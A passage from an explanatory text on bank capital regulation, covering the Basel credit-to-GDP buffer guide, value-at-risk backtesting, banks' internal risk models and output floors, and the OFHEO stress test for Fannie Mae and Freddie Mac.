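| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The British crisis began in the third quarter of 2007. The guide would have risen above zero three years before the crisis and first reached its maximum one year before it, giving regulators a very good warning.

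The Basel Committee made the guide only a weak default. Authorities that depart from it must explain why in public, but they may give more weight to other evidence, and the guide "does not need to play a dominant role". Regulators call this *guided discretion*.

### How good a warning the gap gives

The Basel Committee chose the gap after comparing it with other possible signals. Property and share prices rose above trend before crises but usually fell back too early. Bank profits were a good warning sign in Britain and the United States before 2007 but a poor one in most other cases. In all nine crises that the Committee classed as very severe, from Norway in 1990 to Ireland in 2008, the average gap was above 2 in each of the three years before the crisis. In eight of them it was above 10 in the final year. This record somewhat overstates how well the gap predicts crises, because the Committee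 picked the thresholds of 2 and 10 partly to fit past crises.

The credit-to-GDP gap was worse at predicting crises when a country's banks got into trouble abroad. In the year before the German crisis of 2007, Germany's gap averaged about −11 percentage points, so it gave no warning. Setting each bank's buffer as an average of the buffers in the countries where it lends partly fixes this, since a German bank would have needed more capital for loans in a booming foreign market.

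In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (2011), the Federal Reserve economists Edge and Meisenzahl raised a more basic objection. They estimated the US gap for each quarter from 1980 to 2010, first using only data up to that quarter and then using all the data to the end of 2010. With most of the methods they tried for estimating the trend, the revisions were about as large as the gap itself, and the early and final estimates had opposite signs 25 to 40% of the time. The Basel Committee's method did somewhat better than most.

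Revised statistics had caused much of the Taylor rule's trouble in Orphanides's work, but they explained little of the revision to the credit-to-GDP gap. Nearly all of that revision came from re-estimating the trend. When credit rises quickly, nobody can tell from the latest quarters whether the rise is a boom or a lasting change, and the filter's estimate of the trend changes once later quarters are available.

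Edge and Meisenzahl then examined how acting on the early estimates would have affected bank capital and lending. They treated a gap in the top tenth of its past values as the signal to raise the buffer, a different test from the Basel thresholds. Under every method, later data confirmed at most 40% of these signals. Several false alarms came between 2001 and 2003, when the US economy was recovering from a recession. If banks also wanted an extra percentage point of capital for safety, a 2% buffer in mid-2003 would have left them as much as $67 billion short. Research cited in the paper suggests that banks cut lending by $1.86 for each dollar of shortfall, which would mean about $125 billion less lending. With a buffer of only 0.5% and no extra margin, the shortfall would have been about $1 billion.

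Whether 2003 was a false alarm is debatable. In the Basel Committee's own figures, the US gap averaged more than 9 in the year to mid-2003, enough for a buffer of about 2.3%, and the worst financial crisis since the 1930s began four years later. The boom in between also raises the trend in the final estimates, which makes lending in 2003 look more normal in hindsight. An accurate measure of excess credit would need that later data, but a warning signal only has to appear before crises and rarely at other times, and the Basel Committee had tested the gap in its one-sided form. A warning four years early is still harmful if it restricts lending during a weak recovery.

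In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (2014), economists at the Bank for International Settlements accepted many of the criticisms of the gap but thought that some critics had misunderstood its role. They defended it as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. In a 2013 paper, Giese found that the gap had signalled past British crises and that Edge and Meisenzahl's objection did not appear to matter much in Britain. Both defences concern the build-up of risk before a crisis, but the formula has a much worse problem once the crisis arrives.

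### Releasing the buffer

In the first quarter of 2009, with the British economy shrinking, the gap reached its highest value in the table and the guide was still at its maximum. This was partly because a fall in GDP raises the ratio of credit to GDP. Suppose credit is 150% of GDP, the gap is 2, and GDP then falls by 5% while debt stays the same. The ratio rises to 158%, the gap to nearly 10, and the guide from zero to almost 2.5%. An authority that followed the formula would therefore require banks to hold more capital just as they began to lose it.

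The Basel Committee knew this and looked for another indicator of when to release the buffer. The extra interest that risky borrowers pay had jumped promptly in 2007, but it had also risen very high after the technology share boom, though no banking crisis followed, and it did not signal the US banking troubles of the late 1980s. No indicator was reliable enough, so the Committee left releases to judgement and told authorities to act promptly.

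The buffer's first large test came in March 2020 with the Covid-19 pandemic, a shock not caused by a credit boom. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero and cancelled an increase to 2% due that December. It said it expected to keep the rate at zero for at least 12 months, so that banks could lend without fearing that the requirement would soon return. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero. The Czech National Bank was more cautious, lowering its rate to 1% in March and 0.5% in June, because it thought banks had enough spare capital and wanted to keep some of the buffer in reserve.

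These decisions relied on officials' forecasts of losses and lending, and no authority could have waited for the credit data. Swedish officials judged that their release had helped, though it is hard to say by how much, since governments were supporting borrowers at the same time. Regulators widely concluded that a buffer helps in an emergency only if it is already above zero, and in many countries the guide had been at zero for years.

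### A buffer for normal times

*The Capital Requirements (Capital Buffers and Macro-prudential Measures) Regulations 2014* required the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee to calculate a buffer guide every quarter, take it into account when setting the buffer, and publish it with the reasons for its decision. The credit boom before 2008 had steepened the trend in Britain's ratio of credit to GDP, and the ratio then fell. The gap between the ratio and its trend became deeply negative, so the guide stayed at zero.

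The Financial Policy Committee set a positive buffer anyway. In April 2016 it adopted 1% as its rate for normal times and announced an initial rate of 0.5%, which it withdrew in July after the vote to leave the European Union. It raised the rate to 0.5% in June 2017 and to 1% that November. In 2019 it doubled the normal rate to 2%, while the Bank reduced other requirements so that banks' total capacity to absorb losses stayed about the same. After the pandemic, it announced a return to 1% in December 2021 and to 2% in July 2022.

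According to the Bank of England's *The Financial Policy Committee's approach to setting the countercyclical capital buffer* (2023), the main reason for starting above zero is that banks need time to build capital. Starting from nothing in a boom might force them to build it quickly and at greater cost. The committee first judges how vulnerable borrowers and markets are, using indicators such as credit growth and asset prices, and then how well banks could withstand a shock. Stress tests inform the second judgement but do not determine the rate. The Bank's analysis suggests that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The guide stops at 2.5%, so it would have been too low even if perfectly timed.

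Other countries followed, and in 2022 the Basel Committee's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* supported this as a voluntary practice. By November 2024 at least 17 jurisdictions had adopted or were adopting such a rate, according to the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024). Their target rates ranged from 0.5% in Greece to 2% in Britain, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Hong Kong had to change its law, which had allowed a buffer above zero only when credit growth was excessive.

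Regulators still use models to help set these rates, but mostly models of losses. The Dutch central bank scaled its rate to the worst losses Dutch banks had accumulated between 2007 and 2016, about €12 billion. Two methods under development at the European Central Bank give roughly 1 to 1.5% for the euro area, depending on how severe a loss the buffer should cover. Officials then use their judgement to adjust the results. The Bank of Spain monitors 16 key indicators, and its supplementary indicators include a version of the credit gap adapted to the Spanish economy.

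### What the formula still does

In Britain the guide has lost its legal role. *The Capital Buffers and Macro-prudential Measures Regulations 2025*, in force since 31 July 2025, no longer mention it and let the Financial Policy Committee consider any variables it finds relevant to risks from the financial cycle. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Capital Buffers and Macro-prudential Measures Regulations 2025* (2025) states that the guide "isn't currently used" because the committee considers other measures more relevant. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, discussed the changes with banks and building societies, and no one objected. The Bank of England must still publish the credit-to-GDP ratio, its deviation from trend and the reasons for each decision.

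The committee has recently cited other factors to explain its decisions. In December 2025 it kept the rate at 2%, saying that household and corporate debt was low and that credit conditions matched the economic outlook (Bank of England, *Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2025). It kept the rate at 2% again in March 2026, although global economic risks had increased, because banks had enough capital, plenty of liquid assets and sound loans (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). The rate was still 2% in July, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (*BoE's Financial Policy Committee publishes July 2026 financial stability report*, 2026). In practice, the committee now starts from a fixed 2% that it chose itself.

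The case for dropping the guide is strong in a country where it had been at zero for years. A very large boom also raises the trend, which can hide the next boom. If the gap is −15, credit has to rise 17 points relative to its trend before the guide rises above zero. But the formula was designed to make officials respond to a credit boom, when higher capital requirements are unpopular with banks and borrowers, and Britain has not had a boom like that of the 2000s since the guide was introduced. If a committee keeps the buffer at 2% through the next one, it will have to publish its reasons, but British law will no longer require it to publish the guide alongside them.

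## Banks' own risk models and the capital they must hold

Regulators wrote the guide for the countercyclical buffer themselves and kept the right to ignore it, but they had already given banks far more power in another part of the capital rules. In 1996 the Basel Committee agreed that a large bank could calculate part of its minimum capital with its own model. Basel II, a new standard that took effect in 2007, extended this from trading to lending. Once a supervisor had approved the model, its output set a legal requirement. The bank gained from a lower requirement, since banks regard shareholders' money as more expensive than deposits.

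### Value-at-risk

The first Basel standard, agreed in 1988, required banks to hold capital against the risk that borrowers fail to repay. Large banks also trade bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives, which can lose value without anyone defaulting. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed fixed charges for this market risk. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Committee agreed, keeping the fixed charges for banks without a suitable model. A model can allow for positions that offset each other, and the Committee hoped that recognising these offsets would encourage banks to diversify. American regulators went further in the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996), which required any bank with significant market risk to use its own model.

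These models estimate *value-at-risk* (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability over a stated period. The Committee chose 1% and ten trading days. A VaR of $10 million then means that, according to the model, the bank has a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million over ten days if it keeps its positions unchanged. VaR gives no indication of how much more it could lose. The capital requirement for market risk was

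C = max(yesterday's VaR, m × average VaR over the previous 60 business days)

where the multiplier m was at least 3. Yesterday's figure therefore mattered only if VaR had suddenly risen to more than three times its recent average.

Many banks objected to the multiplier, some arguing that their models were already precise. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) gives the reasons for keeping it. Extreme price movements are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply, volatility can change abruptly, and models based on end-of-day positions miss trading during the day. The capital requirement also had to cover losses that build up over much longer than ten days. The multiplier was partly an allowance for *model risk*, the chance of harm from a model that is wrong or misused.

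The Committee also wanted banks with bad models to hold more capital. To look for such models it used *backtesting*, which compares a model's past predictions with what then happened. Every quarter the bank counts the days in the past 250 on which it lost more than its model's one-day VaR. An accurate model should produce two or three such breaches. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts the results into a green zone (0 to 4 breaches), a yellow zone (5 to 9) and a red zone (10 or more). The last two columns below, calculated from the framework's probabilities, give the chance of at least that many breaches, first for an accurate model and then for one whose VaR covers only 97% of days.

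| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Accurate model | 97% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | | |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% | 87.2% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% | 76.3% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% | 62.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% | 47.6% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

If a bank's one-day VaR is steady at $4 million, its ten-day VaR is about $12.6 million under the Committee's rule letting banks multiply the one-day figure by the square root of ten. The bank must hold three times that amount, or $37.9 million, in capital. If it has lost more than $4 million on seven of the past 250 days, the multiplier rises from 3 to 3.65 and the requirement rises to $46.2 million. To combine market risk with credit risk in one capital ratio, the bank multiplies the requirement by 12.5, the inverse of the 8% minimum, so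 the higher multiplier adds about $103 million to its risk-weighted assets.

In the yellow zone, the supervisor applies the higher multiplier unless the bank can demonstrate that its model is sound, for instance by showing that the breaches occurred because markets had become far more volatile than anyone expected. The Committee had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". In the red zone, supervisors should raise the multiplier to 4 without debate. The Committee allowed an exception only in extraordinary circumstances, such as an abrupt change in how markets behave that produces many breaches for a single reason.

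A year of trading is too short to catch moderate errors reliably. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a bank that reports VaR about 12% too low covers 98% of days instead of 99%. By the Committee's figures, such a bank has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone and avoiding a penalty. The Committee knew that no cut-off would catch bad models without also penalising many good ones, but preferred an imperfect test to supervisors' judgement alone.

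The choice of past data caused a bigger problem. Banks had to use at least a year of market prices, and the Committee noted in 1996 that a short period could give a very low measure of risk after a long calm. Markets were calm in the years before the 2007 crisis, and when the calm ended, many banks' trading losses far exceeded the capital they had been required to hold against them. In 2009 the Committee added a second capital charge, calculated from prices in a past period of severe stress.

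In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng investigated whether banks also understated their risk. They compared the VaR that banks reported with their later trading results. When a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR substantially more often in the next quarter. The effect was strongest at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain. Turbulent markets could explain part of this, because they reduce a bank's capital and cause breaches at the same time. Begley and colleagues therefore also used the steps in the Committee's penalty schedule, which change how much a bank gains by underreporting risk, and again found a link between that gain and underreporting. Because their evidence covers many banks and years, it is more informative about the rule than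 any single scandal, including JPMorgan's losses of 2012.

### From a default probability to a capital requirement

Under the 1988 standard, every loan to a company had the same 100% risk weight, which encouraged banks to lend to weaker companies because these pay more interest. Basel II let a bank choose between fixed weights (the standard approach) and the *internal ratings-based* (IRB) approach, in which its own estimates determine the weight.

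The most important estimate is the *probability of default* (PD), the chance that a borrower will default within the next year. In the simpler, "foundation" version of the IRB approach it is the only one the bank makes, and regulators supply the rest. The capital required per euro of an unsecured company loan is

K = 1.06 × A × L × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

Here L is the share of the loan the bank loses after a default, which regulators set at 45%. R is the assumed correlation between the fortunes of different firms. N is the cumulative normal distribution, and G is its inverse. A is an adjustment for the length of the loan, and 1.06 is a scaling factor.

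The term with N estimates the share of such firms that would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. For a PD of 0.38%, R is about 0.22 and the share is 8.3%. Subtracting the 0.38% that default in an average year leaves about 7.9%. If the bank loses 45% of that amount, it loses 3.6% of its loans. Multiplying this by A, which is about 1.37 for a loan of two and a half years, and by the scaling factor gives €5.19 of capital for every €100 lent. Dividing by 8% gives a risk weight of 65%.

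The capital a bank must hold rises steeply with the estimated probability of default (PD) for safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. Lowering the estimate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the capital for a €100 loan from €7.83 to €5.90, while lowering it from 2.5% to 2% cuts the capital by €0.62. A bank that wants to hold less capital therefore gains most by lowering its estimates for safe borrowers.

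Supervisors approved these models one at a time. In Germany a bank first submitted a plan that divided its loans into portfolios, such as mortgages or loans to small firms, and set a timetable of at most five years for moving them to the new approach. Before moving a portfolio, the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model measured risk properly. Once the model was approved, the bank could not reverse the decision or move individual loans in or out, and it had to validate the model every year. Loan officers could override estimates they thought unreasonable, but if they did so too often, the supervisor could ask for a revised model.

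### The German comparison

This gradual approval created unusually good conditions for a study. While a bank waited for permission, it had some portfolios in which its PD estimates determined capital and others in which it reported estimates that had no effect on capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the register in which Germany's central bank records loans of €1.5 million or more. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 large ones adopted the IRB approach. Their averages for these 45 banks from 2008 to 2012 already look odd:

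| | Loans under approved models | Loans still under the standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Reported default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans that banks reported as safer defaulted more often, and the banks charged more for them.

The two groups might contain different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at firms that had borrowed from two of these banks, one whose model for the loan had been approved and one whose model was still awaiting approval. Both banks were estimating the firm's probability of default (PD) over the coming year. German loan contracts make a default on one loan a default on all of them, so the terms of each loan should not affect the estimate. For the same firm in the same year, estimates used to set capital requirements were 22 to 29% lower than estimates that were not.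 At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting an underestimate of that size would raise the capital requirement from €5.19 per €100 lent to between €5.85 and €6.09.

The errors were largest for the loans where they saved banks the most capital. In the quarter of model-based loans with the lowest reported probabilities of default (PDs), the average PD was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. In the riskiest quarter, the actual default rate was only 1.2 times the reported one. Banks with thin capital also reported lower PDs than better capitalised banks for the same firm in the same year. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of the model-based loans, 76% more than the rules required. About €24 billion of this came from the loans with the lowest PDs.

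Poor model quality could not easily explain the pattern. Supervisors had approved the better models first, and those models were better than the others at identifying which borrowers would default. The approved models ranked firms well by risk but underestimated the overall level of risk.

The gap came mainly from new loans. Banks did not lower their estimates on the day a portfolio moved to the new approach, which a supervisor would have noticed. Under approved models, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2009 by 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that loan officers stopped recording unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a firm's management. This is a form of Goodhart's law, since the estimates became less reliable once capital depended on them.

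Banks that adopted the IRB approach then increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not. Only large banks could afford the necessary systems, so a rule intended to match capital to risk also helped them take business from smaller banks.

Behn and colleagues don't accuse banks of fraud, and they don't judge whether the reform did more harm than good, since the additional lending may have helped the firms that received it. They also consider whether banks could have underestimated the risk unintentionally. A firm may borrow from whichever bank views it most favourably, so new loans would tend to come from banks whose models are too optimistic about that borrower. They argue that the higher interest rates on these loans indicate that banks knew they were riskier. But the credit register does not contain interest rates, so the researchers had to infer them from repayments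 and company accounts, and could do so for fewer than 12,000 of nearly 300,000 observations. The evidence that the risk estimates were too low is therefore much stronger than the evidence that banks knew it.

The €34.7 billion is also a rough calculation, because it uses defaults from a period that included the 2009 recession, when even a good long-run estimate would have been too low. Still, the default probabilities that banks reported under approved models were below actual default rates in all five years, including the recovery.

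Supervisors may have missed this because they examined hundreds of models one by one, each with relatively few defaults to judge it by, and did not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues could pool all the models and compare different banks' assessments of the same firm. They also mention that banks may have captured their supervisors, and consider their results compatible with either explanation.

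### Same portfolio, different answers

Supervisors can make a similar comparison by giving many banks the same portfolio. The 1996 rules already required every bank that wanted to use its own model to be able to evaluate a test portfolio, and the Basel Committee used the method on a large scale after the financial crisis. In the trading exercise of the Basel Committee (2013), 15 international banks calculated the risk of the same hypothetical positions, and their results differed substantially. A follow-up, the *Second report on risk-weighted assets for market risk in the trading book*, found that the variation typically increased with the complexity of the positions. Hypothetical portfolios can show only how far models could diverge, because a bank may hold few of the positions for which its model gives unusual results.

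For lending, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) drew on data from more than 100 major banks. Up to three-quarters of the variation in their average risk weights reflected real differences in their assets, as it should under a risk-based rule, and the rest came from the practices of banks and supervisors. The Committee also compared how 32 banks rated the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For a few outliers, these differences could move a capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction. As in Germany, the models were more reliable at ranking risks than at estimating the level of risk, which determines the capital requirement.

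### Floors under the models

In 2017 the Committee withdrew some of the freedom it had given banks to use their own models, and went furthest with *operational risk*, the risk of losses from fraud, lawsuits, failed computer systems and the like. Basel II had let banks use models to estimate the annual loss that they would exceed in only one year in a thousand. No bank has enough history to estimate such a figure from its own records. The models were also complicated, and their results were hard to compare. The Committee stopped banks from using them to calculate required capital and replaced them with a formula based mainly on a bank's income, with an adjustment for its past losses.

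Banks can still use their own credit models, but with less freedom. For loans to other banks and to large companies, they may now estimate only the probability of default, and no estimate for a company may be below 0.05%. That minimum would have done little about the German problem, because the average estimate for even the safest group of loans was already 0.06%.

The *output floor* is a stronger limit. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved models and once with the standard approaches, and the total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard one. If its models give €600 million and the standard approaches give €1,000 million, it must use €725 million. With a minimum capital requirement of 8%, it must then hold €58 million instead of €48 million. The floor applies whether or not the supervisor has judged the bank's models to be wrong.

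Critics of the floor argue that it discards information about risk. For example, a bank might lend €1,000 million to companies without external credit ratings, which all have a standard risk weight of 100%. If each company has a PD of 0.1%, the model gives a risk weight of about 30%, and the floor raises risk-weighted assets from €300 million to €725 million. If the bank replaces these companies with ones that have a PD of 0.5%, the model's risk weight rises to about 70%, but risk-weighted assets stay at €725 million. The bank can therefore earn more interest by lending to companies that are five times as likely to default, without needing more capital, which is the incentive Basel II was supposed to remove.

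The critics are right that the models contain information about risk, as the German models did rank borrowers better after approval. But the floor matters most for loans that models rate as very safe, and in Germany those estimates were the least accurate. For the quarter of loans rated safest, the reported default probabilities implied €1.90 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending, while actual defaults implied €6.10. A floor of 72.5% of the standard requirement, applied to those loans alone, would have required €5.80. In practice the floor applies to the whole bank, so a high figure in one portfolio can offset a low one in another.

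Regulators could instead multiply the models' results, as they do with VaR. This would preserve the ranking of borrowers, but a single multiplier would require too much capital from banks that estimated honestly. It also could not correct an error that was almost tenfold for the safest borrowers and small for the riskiest. A penalty based on each bank's own record would be fairer but is hard to design for loans, because a trading desk produces about 250 results a year, while a loan portfolio has one default rate a year, and defaults cluster in recessions.

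Behn and colleagues doubt that the problem would disappear if supervisors supplied the models, because banks would still adapt to whatever determined their capital. They favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States is about to abandon internal models for credit risk. For years, its largest banks have had to meet capital requirements under both a standard and a model-based calculation, so their models could raise their requirement above the standard one but not lower it. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal banking agencies proposed a single method for these banks, which generally would not rely on internal models, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. An abandoned 2023 version included a 72.5% floor, according to Simpson Thacher (2026), another law firm. Gayed (2026) reports in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank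 Capital* that the Federal Reserve's board has scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026.

The American proposal keeps models for market risk but narrows their use. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes a shift from models covering a whole bank to models for individual trading desks. According to Fox Rothschild (2026), the proposal also replaces VaR with *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases. Unlike VaR, this measure reflects the size of extreme losses.

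Both changes follow the Basel Committee's newer standard for market risk, which also gives backtesting more force. Under the 1996 rules, a poor record mainly raised the capital a bank had to hold. Under the newer standard, a bank loses permission to use its model for a desk, and must go back to the standard formula, if the desk has more than 12 breaches of its 99% VaR in a year or more than 30 at 97.5%.

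The European Union still lets banks use their own credit models but sets a floor on the resulting capital requirements. The floor started at 50% in January 2025, is 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030, with temporary relief for some mortgages and loans to unrated companies. The EU has been slower on market risk. In 2025 the European Commission postponed the new market risk rules for a second time, to January 2027, largely because it did not want European banks to face them before their American competitors.

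In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, plans to introduce the floor at 60% on 1 January 2027 and raise it to 72.5% by 2030. Under the same plan, banks will have to wait until 2028 to use their own models under the new market risk rules.

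## Stress tests that set capital: Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the large US banks

A supervisor who distrusts banks' own models can build a single model and apply it to every firm, though Behn and colleagues doubted that this would stop banks from adapting. US regulators have tried this twice, using a *stress test*, an estimate of an institution's losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical severe downturn. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) used one from 2002 to 2008 to set capital for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of American housing finance. It had to publish every equation and coefficient, and never updated them. The Federal Reserve has used a stress test to set capital for the largest banks since 2020. It revised its models regularly but kept the full equations confidential until 2025, when it published them under pressure from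 a lawsuit.

### A ten-year test written into law

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders. They keep some and bundle the rest into securities, guaranteeing investors against default. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgage debt. A 1992 law, the Federal Housing Enterprises Financial Safety and Soundness Act, created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise them and gave them two capital requirements. One was a fixed minimum of 2.5% of the assets on their books plus 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed for others. The other would be set by a stress test that OFHEO had to build.

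Congress wrote many of the test's terms into law. Each company needed enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions, plus 30% for mismanagement and operational failures. The law prescribed two paths for the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, one rising and one falling. In OFHEO's version, the yield moved for twelve months and then stayed at its new level for nine years. It could fall to no less than half its recent average and rise to no more than 1.75 times that average, so an average of 5% set limits of 2.5% and 8.75%.

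The law required OFHEO to find the worst record of mortgage losses in any group of neighbouring states with at least 5% of the US population, over at least two years of lending. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. It then assumed that house prices across the country would move as they had from 1984 to 1993 in the region containing most of those states.

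Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. In any quarter a borrower can default, repay early or keep paying. OFHEO's model gave the probability of default as

P(default) = e^D / (1 + e^D + e^R)

where D is a score for default and R a score for early repayment. Each score adds up coefficients for the loan's characteristics, such as its age and its size relative to the value of the house. In the default score, a loan of more than 90% of the house's value had a coefficient of 0.233, and a loan of 60% or less had −1.150. The difference is 1.383, and e to the power of 1.383 is about 4, so the larger loan was about four times as likely to default if the two were otherwise alike. House prices entered mainly through the chance that a borrower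 owed more than the house was worth. Moving from the lowest category, under 5%, to the highest, over 35%, multiplied the risk of default by about 11.

Every quarter OFHEO ran the companies' current mortgages through the model for 40 future quarters, under both interest-rate paths. It set the losses on defaulted loans against the fees on loans that borrowers were still paying, and discounted the result to the present. The companies had to meet the higher of the two resulting requirements. OFHEO ignored any mortgages the companies might buy later, an assumption known as "no new business".

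OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test. It published parts of it for comment in 1996 and 1999, issued the final rule in 2001 and applied it from the third quarter of 2002. In a 2002 paper in a Fannie Mae series, Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero".

### What the model missed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force, though Fannie Mae later had to correct its accounts, and the corrected figures only just met the requirement in 2003. In early 2008, when house prices had already fallen a long way, the test still indicated that both companies had substantially more capital than they would need for a ten-year slump. On 6 September the government took control of both companies, which it considered insolvent, and the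 Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

The stress test never constrained Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, because a cruder fixed minimum that ignored risk always required more capital. From 2003 to 2007, Freddie Mac's stress-test requirement stayed below 2% of its assets, while its fixed minimum was between 3% and 4.5%.

Frame and colleagues ran OFHEO's published equations with actual house prices and interest rates to separate errors in the model from errors in the scenario. The model still forecast that only about 0.5% of mortgages would default within two years, both in 2007 and in 2008. The actual figures were about 2% and 2.5%.

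OFHEO had estimated the model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. But in data from 2001 to 2008, a loan of more than 90% of the house's value was 16 times as likely to default as one of less than 60%, up from four times. Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model every quarter using only the previous seven years of data. That alone cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. They also tried adding data such as borrowers' credit scores, local unemployment and county house prices.

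They then recalculated the capital needed for mortgage guarantees under OFHEO's own scenario. The fixed minimum of 0.45% is $900 on a $200,000 mortgage.

| Model | First quarter above the 0.45% minimum | Requirement when the government took control | On a $200,000 mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2008 Q3 | 0.51% | $1,020 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 2007 Q4 | 1.7% | $3,400 |
| Re-estimated, with extra information | 2007 Q2 | 3.7% | $7,400 |

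The published model therefore produced its first warning in the quarter the companies collapsed, more than a year later than the best version would have.

OFHEO's scenario was also too mild. House prices fell 11% from peak to trough in the scenario, compared with an actual fall of 18% after 2006. The scenario also had prices rising by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are most likely to default. Using the actual path of prices, the best version of the model would have shown a shortfall by the third quarter of 2006, two years before the collapse.

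Frame and colleagues criticize the size of the assumed fall in house prices less than its timing, because no national fall of 18% had occurred in the years for which indices existed, and a test severe enough to rule out every failure would make mortgages needlessly expensive. They also chose their extra variables after seeing the crisis. Credit scores were not in wide use when OFHEO estimated its model, but they added little to the improvement, most of which came from unemployment and county house prices. OFHEO would not have needed foresight to re-estimate its existing equation.

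Even the best version had a serious flaw, because it assumed the companies would take on no new business. As a result, it implied that they could have survived the same housing bust two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have counted them. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to keep assuming no new business, because any forecast of future lending would be speculative.

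A warning in 2006 would also have been hard to act on. The capital requirement would have risen sharply just as the market turned, and the companies would have had to raise a lot of money quickly, charge more for guarantees or buy fewer mortgages. Any of these could have deepened the housing slump. A model that produces low requirements for years and then a sudden large increase is a poor basis for a binding formula, even if the increase turns out to be justified.

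### Why OFHEO left the model alone

The 1992 law required OFHEO to put the test through public comment, publish it, and make it specific enough for anyone with the data to apply. OFHEO's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999, "The model can't be a black box." The companies needed to anticipate their capital requirements and investors needed to evaluate the test, so OFHEO printed every equation and parameter in the Federal Register. From then on, OFHEO had to amend a regulation in public whenever it wanted to improve the model.

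Frame and colleagues give this and politics as likely reasons the model lasted so long. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget each year, and couldn't set minimum capital standards or put a failed company into receivership. When it investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, its initial budget for 2005 required that its director be replaced before it received any money. An agency in that position might also have left a confidential model unchanged. The case shows that a published model can go without updates, but it doesn't establish how much publication contributed.

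The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is weak evidence that regulated firms will exploit a published model. Frame and colleagues suggest that the two companies could have taken risks that the model measured poorly. But the credit scores of their new borrowers declined only slightly, and the recorded rise in loans without full proof of income may partly reflect better records. The test's capital requirement was also always below the fixed minimum, so the companies had little reason to tailor their mortgages to it.

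Because OFHEO had published the model's equations, Frame and colleagues could later diagnose its failure. But while the test was in force, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not release data on individual loans, so outsiders could not easily check whether the model still fitted the mortgages.

### From the crisis test to a formula

The Federal Reserve's tests began as an emergency measure. In February 2009 the Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, announced that supervisors would estimate how much the 19 largest US banking companies, each with more than $100 billion in assets, would lose if the recession deepened. Publishing such estimates during a panic was risky, because a bank found short of capital might lose its funding at once. The government reduced that risk by promising public capital to any bank that couldn't cover its shortfall privately. Frame and colleagues regard this promise as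 critical to the test's credibility. Ten of the 19 banks needed more capital, a total of about $75 billion, and nearly all of them raised it without Treasury money.

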